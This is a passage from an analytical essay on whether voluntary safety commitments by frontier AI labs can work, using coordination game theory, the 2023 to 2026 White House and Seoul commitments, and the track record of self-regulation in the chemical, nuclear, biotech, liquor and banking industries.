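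The minimum standard is more likely to rise if someone other than the members can raise it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. A court can provide some of this outside pressure after an accident, as Judge Hand did. Labs could also give the standard an expiry date, with a stricter version taking effect if they fail to agree on a new one. A reluctant lab could then no longer keep the weaker standard in force by delaying agreement.

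## What happens when a government brings the labs together?

Governments have persuaded groups of AI companies to sign shared safety promises three times since 2023: the White House in July 2023, the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House again in September 2026. None of the promises carries a penalty, so the governments could influence the companies only indirectly. A joint signing may make each company more confident that the others will be careful, which is equilibrium selection in the strict sense. Companies may also sign because they expect a harsher law if they don't, in which case the government has changed their payoffs.

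### A bystander directing traffic

The law professor Richard McAdams argued in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that people obey laws partly because a law affects what they expect of each other. If the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a bystander starts directing cars, drivers follow the hand signals even though the bystander can't punish them. They do so because a driver signaled to stop expects the cross traffic to move and would rather wait than crash. In McAdams's view, a police officer or a statute has the same kind of influence, on top of any fear of punishment.

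McAdams and Janice Nadler tested this in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005). Pairs of people played a game in which each could insist or give way, and both did badly if both insisted. The game had two equilibria, each with one player insisting and the other giving way. The one who insisted earned more, so the players preferred different equilibria. When a message beforehand pointed to one of them, that outcome became more common, even if everyone knew that a random spinner had picked it. A message from another participant worked better than the spinner only if that person had earned the role on merit.

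People will thus often accept a recommendation that gives them the smaller share. This is encouraging for AI labs, because any common rule will suit some of them better than others. But people don't follow every recommendation. In *Credible Assignments in Coordination Games* (1992), Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio had an arbiter publicly recommend a choice to each player in games with several equilibria. Players generally followed the arbiter when the equilibria were equally good, but many ignored a recommendation that left both of them worse off than another equilibrium.

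If the two-lab payoff table is right, a government that recommends joint care is in a good position by this standard, because both labs prefer that equilibrium. If the labs are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, joint care isn't an equilibrium, and the government is asking each lab to do something it would regret.

A government's recommendation also avoids Aumann's objection to cheap talk, because a government gains nothing from tricking one lab into being careful alone. But the government can't see into the labs either, so its recommendation helps Lab A only as far as Lab A expects Lab B to follow it. Suppose Lab A thinks Lab B will follow a recommendation to be careful with probability s, and otherwise has the same 60% chance of being careful as it would without any meeting. Lab A's estimate of the chance that Lab B will be careful is then s + 0.6(1 − s), which is above the required 75% if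 s is above 37.5%. If the chance without a meeting is 40%, s has to be above about 58%.

### The threat behind the invitation

Labs have other reasons to accept a government's invitation. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (May 2026) reported that the labs were cooperating with the White House because they saw a need to "avoid more draconian steps".

Suppose Congress would pass a law that lowers both labs' payoffs by 1 if either one raced. Racing alone then brings 7, joint racing brings 4, and being careful alone brings only 1, because the law applies to the careful lab too. Lab A now needs to be 60% sure that Lab B will be careful, down from 75%. If the penalty fell only on labs that raced, 50% would be enough. A threat to regulate the whole industry is therefore less effective than a targeted one, because it also penalises a careful lab when its rival races.

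The two effects should last for different lengths of time. A threat works only while companies believe it, so careful behaviour should fade when the government loses interest. Expectations can outlast the event that created them, as they did in Brandts and Cooper's experiment.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available.

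Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies didn't say how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model, or when they would make a model available for anyone to download. A lab could keep its promise to test a model, find a serious danger and still release the model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. They looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

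| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The average company scored 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, and Apple scored 13%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The figure for weight security depends on Palantir, a data analytics company that scored 0% in the paper's text and 100% in its table. Either way, at least ten companies scored 0% on weight security. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because half of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images and so met that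 commitment automatically.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. The companies promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. For a rival, however, silence has almost the same effect as a broken promise, because a lab can't tell from Meta's signature alone whether Meta protects its weights.

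A high score doesn't prove that the commitments worked, either. Wang and colleagues measured what companies were doing at the end of 2024 but not what they had been doing before July 2023. They suspect that the first signers did better because the commitments already suited the way they worked, and the pattern of scores supports this. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government unpublished information, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. These agreements are the most likely effect of the commitments, since the institute didn't exist when the companies signed the commitments. But the agreements also depended on the government creating the institute.

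The White House said in July 2024 that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the previous October, had built on the commitments. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The voluntary commitments outlasted the binding order because nobody withdrew them, but by then no one in government was asking companies how they were meeting them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

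Governments had a warning about vague promises before the Seoul summit. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

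At Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China made a more definite commitment to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable and explain what it would do as a model approached them. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds.

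In Seoul, most of the leading labs together promised to stop regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic later dropped its own promise to pause, and OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards. The Seoul signers had allowed themselves to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, but they had not named anyone to decide whether a change broke the promise.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 companies at the 10 February 2025 deadline. Ten had missed at least one part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

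More companies published frameworks later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had done what they promised, according to METR's list. These were ten of the original 16 signers and two of the four that had joined since. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices, and six had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the six included all three Chinese signers.

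The frameworks were weaker than their number suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many left the most important decisions open by writing that they "may consider" a pause. Some also loosened their frameworks in later versions without clearly explaining why.

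The scoring criteria were demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods and AI companies had only a year or two. A company can also do more than it writes down. Still, the part of the Seoul promise that the companies filled in least was the thresholds, which rivals could have used to tell when a lab would stop.

There is better evidence that the Seoul commitments changed something than that the 2023 commitments did. Only three companies had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline, and this timing is hard to explain without the promise. The threat of American regulation cannot explain it, since Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks earlier. The European Union's AI Act could help explain it, because the Act's duties for the most powerful models were due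 to begin that August, and a company that needed a framework to comply would lose little by publishing it in time for the Paris summit.

The signers also did best on the part of the promise that anyone could check, which was publishing a document by 10 February. That requirement is as clear as Schelling's "no gas", while the question of whether a company's thresholds are strict enough is more like "some gas". As the theory of focal points would predict, the companies converged on publishing a document and left open how much care to take.

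### The White House accord of 2026

The Trump administration initially had little interest in AI safety promises but became involved as models got better at hacking. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, which Politico called a victory for the industry. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy as more about cybersecurity and national security than AI safety in general.

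In early August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Companies that have read a private rulebook can use it to coordinate, but a company that hasn't read it can neither follow it nor know whether the others do.

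The next meeting was much more public. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text sets out four layers of control for each company:

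- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and they should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

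The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord.

Part of the accord would probably have happened without it. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised outside reviews of how well they followed their own frameworks by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). By the signing, Anthropic had also promised embedded evaluators, and Altman had said OpenAI would follow.

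The accord could make more difference at the other companies. The review of the 12 frameworks found that seven companies had no provision for internal audit and most had no senior executive dedicated to risk. Internal checks matter because a company can ignore its own staff. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded employees' worries about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident.

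Meta's signature is harder to interpret. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which offers companies legal advantages, yet it signed the American accord, which offers none. Perhaps Meta thinks an invitation from its own president matters more than one from Brussels. It may also have found the accord easier to sign because it commits companies to so much less. Meta had also signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments, so its signature doesn't show that the accord reached a company that earlier rounds had missed.

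The accord's strength as a selection device is that the leaders of six rival labs signed the same text together, in front of cameras, so each lab knew that the others had seen it sign. Its weakness is that auditors and checking teams report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers of controls would warn a rival that a lab had cheated. Nor do they limit how fast a company develops its models, although the labs' leaders had called for pacing two weeks earlier.

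### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six signers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The White House published the resulting dates that evening. The wording in the table comes from passages of its statement in a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which appeared three days later.

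| Deadline | Step for each company | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

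The dates make the accord much easier to check, since anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor. Judging by Seoul, most companies will probably meet the dates, at least on paper. Outsiders will learn less about what the auditors are doing. Stan points out that the audits have no completion deadline, and the arrangement remains voluntary.

The "minimum internal standards" may matter most, but they are also the vaguest. Each company sets its own, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different minimums. One could require a human to approve any action a model takes outside the company's network, while another requires only a record of it. Both would have kept their word, but each might suspect the other of cutting corners. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could settle on a common minimum, but each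 company should already have written its own rules by the time the authority opens.

The deadline for hiring an auditor should change little for Anthropic, which already has METR and Accenture. A better measure of the accord is what xAI, Meta and Nvidia announce by the end of December, and whether they choose auditors willing to embarrass them.

### Can a pledge displace a law?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Voluntary commitments by frontier labs had the weakest design of the six, but Rost points out that they are the arrangement in operation for the most capable systems. The weakness is temporary if the commitments are a step towards something stronger. But if they make stronger rules less likely, governments may be making the world less safe by asking for them.

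*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models how an industry can head off a law by restraining itself. Campaigners have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so the industry can do just enough that the campaign no longer seems worthwhile. The public may still gain, because it gets some restraint without a political fight. But the industry restrains itself only as much as the threat of a law requires. In American data on toxic chemicals, companies cut their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups.

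The payoff table suggests which labs would prefer a pledge to a law. Suppose a law would make both labs careful, but paperwork and delay would reduce each lab's payoff from 9 to 9 − k. Under a pledge, both labs are careful with probability P and otherwise both race, so each lab's expected payoff is 5 + 4P. A lab should prefer the law if k is below 4(1 − P). If it thinks the pledge has a 50% chance of holding, it should accept a law that reduces its payoff by up to 2. If it is 90% sure that the pledge will hold, it should accept a reduction of only up to 0.4. A lab might therefore oppose a law because it trusts its rivals or expects the law to be clumsy. It might also intend to race, and an outsider can't easily tell these motives apart.

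Those who see the accord as a beginning can point to its text, in which the signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that "this is a start". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard that companies enforce on themselves, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Cato is not hoping for a statute, so the accord's supporters do not all want it to lead to legislation.

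OpenAI wants federal rules eventually, and in June 2026 its *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed the earlier White House commitments among their building blocks. Past rules give this view some support. Biden's executive order built on the promises companies made in 2023, and lawmakers in California and the EU later based requirements on the kind of framework that companies had promised at Seoul. In both cases, officials found it easier to require what companies had already agreed to do.

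Critics of the accord focus on who offered it and why. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm to Americans. The Axios report from May fits this reading, since companies that join to avoid tougher measures will offer only as much as they need to.

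It is difficult to say that the accord displaced a particular law, because Congress was already at an impasse and no law was close to passing. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Several of the signers had also been asking for rules. Amodei proposed a law in November, six weeks after signing, which he would not have done if he regarded the accord as a substitute for legislation. The accord is more likely to affect Congress later, if the next incident leads members to ask whether to give the companies' promises more time.

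Governments differed from one round to the next in whether they intended the commitments to lead to law, so a pledge with the same wording could lead to a law under one government and replace it under another. In 2023 the companies agreed to keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. In 2026 the signers mentioned law only as a possibility, and the president who hosted them did not want it.

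Even without new legislation, the accord could gain some legal force. A company that copies the accord's four layers into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 would face a penalty for ignoring them. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misleads consumers about what it does. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

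The deadlines will also show how much of the threat remains. If a company misses them and the government does nothing, the other signers will learn that they can break a promise to the president without penalty. The next time a government brings the labs together, each will have less reason to expect the others to keep the commitments they sign.

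## What did other industries achieve by regulating themselves?

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, biologists, distillers and banks all promised to police themselves before AI companies signed the White House accord. Some kept up their promises for decades, so researchers have been able to check what happened. The results depended on who could break the promise, who would notice, and what would happen next.

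### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to follow. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices for preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and dealing with neighbours.

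The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say how much a company could pollute, so a company could in principle meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member could therefore save money by doing nothing, and the association would have trouble finding out. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for persistent breaches, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

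Outsiders could check the results only because federal law had required factories to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it released more.

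Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known, or had plants that polluted more than similar plants. Members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. In one analysis they cut it more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted releases in these years, but it was the non-members that sped up their reductions after 1990.

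King and Lenox think that a shared badge can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes companies look alike, so a polluter can join to hide its poor performance and then make less effort. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three such problems. Poor performers may be the most eager to join (adverse selection), members may do less once they are in (moral hazard), and companies outside may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

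The same thing could happen with AI labs. Suppose Lab A thinks there is a 60% chance that Lab B is careful. If half of careful labs would join a safety programme but three-quarters of careless ones would, Lab A should lower its estimate to 50% when Lab B joins. Membership would then be a small warning sign. A programme that anyone can join and nobody is thrown out of can't raise trust unless careful labs are much keener to join than careless ones.

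Polluters may have had better motives, though. They had the most to learn from other members and were the most likely targets of lawsuits and inspections. King and Lenox also point out that members may have reported their releases more thoroughly, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

### Did membership cause the difference?

Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the two groups would have behaved differently anyway. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by using reasons for joining that are unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there, joining Responsible Care costs the company less because it has to make some of the changes anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has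 changed. Differences between such plants and similar non-member plants are more likely to be caused by the programme.

In a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of cuts.

The size of this estimate is uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to a plant's workforce, found no average effect in most analyses and a 7% to 9% increase in some. But neither the draft nor the later version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, and King and Lenox found no benefit either.

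The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching each member's plant with a similar non-member's gave an estimate less than a quarter as large. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

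Companies have good reason to use what they learn from other members about preventing accidents, which can destroy their own plants and injure their own workers. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. This probably explains why the same companies, under the same programme, improved on accidents but not on pollution. AI labs might likewise learn from each other how to prevent the theft of their models, and still not slow down for the public's sake.

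### What outside auditors added

From 2005 the association required members to have an outside auditor certify them. Most critics of self-regulation recommend this remedy, and the signers of the White House accord have agreed to do something close to it.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

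Members may already have made the easiest safety improvements before 2005, which would leave auditors little to add on accidents. That can't explain the result for pollution, where there had been no earlier improvement. A likelier reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system (its policies, procedures and records), and a company can have all of these and still pollute more than its neighbours.

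King was more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report that credited his research with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise". The later studies suggest that this was premature. The programme still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reported nearly 1,200 plants with outside audits and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so it doesn't show whether the programme made a difference.

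### The nuclear industry's inspectors

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Nine months later, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard history, calls INPO's success surprising. The title fits because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities, which put them in something close to a weakest-link game.

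A utility could defect by skimping on maintenance or training, but it would have trouble hiding this. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, some for that inspection only and none from the utility under review. The team studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site.

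Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. The public never saw these grades. The head of a company with a site graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, which a former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

The nuclear industry's mutual insurer saw the ratings that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each site, and it charged higher premiums to sites with poor ratings. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, or risk losing its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011.

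Insurance of this kind changes payoffs as well as expectations. Suppose a similar surcharge reduces the payoff from racing by 2 in the two-lab table. Racing then yields 6 against a careful rival and 3 against a racing one, while being careful still yields 9 and 2. A lab would do better by being careful if it thought its rival was more than 25% likely to be careful, down from 75% without the surcharge. A surcharge of more than 3 would remove the racing equilibrium.

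### The regulator behind INPO

Peer pressure sometimes failed, and the best-documented example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. They returned, wrote letters and met managers of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, but got no satisfactory response. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan for reopening, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

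INPO's inspectors needed more than two years and a government order to change one plant. Afterwards other utilities took INPO more seriously. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it when a plant had serious problems. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and they think the NRC's presence is one reason INPO succeeded when Responsible Care did not.

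The U.S. nuclear power industry's safety record became much better. According to *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998), by the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from 7.3 per plant in 1980 to almost none in 1997. Workers' total radiation exposure per reactor fell by at least 70%. The plants also became more productive, generating 57.5% of their maximum output in the mid-1980s and nearly 90% by the early 2000s, according to Gallier's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* (2022).

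It is difficult to say how much of this INPO caused, because every nuclear utility joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators would have learned something from experience anyway.

INPO's inspections did not prevent a failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC had recently put the plant in its top category. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. Karpf raised the same doubt about Anthropic's evaluators.

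Blandford and May (2012) view INPO more favourably in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*. They call it a well-balanced combination of openness and privacy because it keeps each plant's rating confidential but shares what it learns about operations. They consider a strong, independent regulator necessary but not sufficient for nuclear safety.

### Why utilities had less reason to cheat

Nuclear utilities also had an advantage that AI labs lack. Most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by public authorities, so a utility that cut corners couldn't take its neighbour's customers. Even before INPO did anything, a utility gained little from being careless while the others were careful. Much of what INPO asked for was also profitable, because a reactor that has fewer emergency shutdowns sells more power. An AI lab that delays a model for an extra month of testing may lose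 customers to a lab that doesn't.

Their plants were also similar enough that inspectors from one company could learn from another without exposing many trade secrets. Officials doubted this would be true of offshore oil drilling, where companies guard their methods. It is even less true of frontier AI, as METR found when Anthropic removed the most informative evidence from its report.

The American Petroleum Institute set the oil industry's standards and was also its main lobbyist. An industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". For years, the institute resisted a rule that would have required every company to operate a full safety management system. Between 2004 and 2009, workers on offshore rigs in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although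 many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission concluded that any safety body for oil drilling had to be separate from the institute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will face a similar choice about whether their planned standards authority may also lobby for them in Washington.

### Biologists who stopped and started again

Molecular biologists went further than any of these industries by stopping some of their work completely. In the early 1970s they had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared this might create bacteria that caused untreatable infections or spread cancer. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into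 bacteria.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The request was narrow and temporary, since the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They replaced the pause with precautions scaled to the estimated danger of each experiment, and agreed that scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous ones.

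In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the biomedical research in the United States, made a stricter version of these rules a condition of its grants. Researchers who broke them could now lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used altered genes to treat two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost his post as head of a division and some of his federal funding.

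Scientists were well placed to watch each other because relatively few of them had mastered the new methods. A biologist who secretly ran a forbidden experiment would also have gained little, because the reward came from publishing it. An AI lab, by contrast, can profit from a secret model by using it to do research or write code.

Little money was at stake at first, too. Genentech, the first major company based on the new methods, opened in 1976. The NIH rules did not bind private companies, though many followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have covered everyone but passed none, partly because the scientists' own arrangements seemed to be working.

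No known outbreak has come from this research, but we can infer little about the pause from that, because the dangers turned out to be smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. The NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. Asilomar is good evidence that competitors can stop for seven months when the request is precise and they know how the pause will end, but weaker evidence that they can sustain a long pause with billions of dollars at stake.

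### A certificate for good management

ISO 14001, first published in 1996, is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. Each site earns its own certificate from an outside auditor and can lose it. Companies do not adopt the standard together to protect a shared name. Like the codes of Responsible Care, it prescribes procedures but sets no limits on pollution.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, became better at complying with environmental law. They describe the standard as a club whose members share a good reputation that outsiders can't use. To gain that reputation, a company might take costly steps it would otherwise skip. Customers sometimes made the benefit more tangible, as when Ford and General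 Motors told their suppliers in 1999 to become certified.

Well-run facilities are probably more likely both to join and to obey the law, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would credit the standard with the effects of existing good management. Potoski and Prakash corrected for this by jointly estimating how likely each facility was to join and how well it complied. This method allows for qualities that researchers cannot measure directly, such as a manager's conscientiousness, if they influence both. It is only as good as the information about why facilities join, which must include something that has no effect of its own on compliance.

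Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), applied the same kind of correction and concluded that members on average also polluted less.

The results for ISO 14001 are better than those for Responsible Care, although both schemes concentrate on procedures. One difference is that ISO 14001 had outside auditors from the beginning, but auditors added nothing measurable when the chemical industry brought them in. Another is that government inspectors already checked whether companies obeyed environmental law and could punish those that didn't. Good procedures may help a company do what a regulator demands without making it do much more. For AI labs, that would make certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 more useful where there is a law to comply with.

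### The liquor advertisement that ended a 48-year ban

American distillers stopped advertising on radio in 1936 and extended the ban to television in 1948. Any distiller could break the ban at any time, and everybody would know as soon as the advertisement aired. The distillers had not agreed on a penalty, but for about three decades broadcasters helped because their own code of conduct also barred advertisements for hard liquor.

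That help disappeared in the early 1980s, when the broadcasters gave up their code after an antitrust suit. Sales of spirits had meanwhile begun a long decline, while brewers and winemakers continued to advertise on television. In June 1996 Seagram ran a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. In November the distillers' trade association lifted the ban for all its members.

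The distillers could detect any breach but could not prevent one. Their only way to punish Seagram was to advertise as well. That threat deters a company only if it would rather have everyone off the air than everyone on it, and by 1996 Seagram probably preferred the equilibrium in which everyone advertised, since liquor could then compete with beer. An AI lab would be in the same position if it came to believe that the danger was small or that it was about to win.

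The four big television networks went on refusing liquor advertisements for years after the distillers gave up their voluntary ban, so its collapse had less effect than it might have had. The networks' reason for refusing was different from the distillers', because they were afraid of annoying Congress and their viewers.

### The banks that left together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the support of the United Nations. Members could leave at any time, but they promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 and to report on them every year. At its peak the alliance had more than 140 members, which held about 40% of the world's banking assets.

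Staying in the alliance became riskier, especially in the United States. In October 2022, nineteen state attorneys general opened an investigation into the six largest American banks and their part in the alliance. Republicans in Congress accused financial firms of forming a climate cartel that broke antitrust law. Banks had also seen many of the biggest members of a similar alliance of insurers leave in 2023 under the same kind of pressure.

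Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan followed, and all six had left by 7 January. Canada's largest banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks left in the spring. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the alliance's rules to try to keep it together. HSBC left in July and Barclays in August, and the alliance shut down in October.

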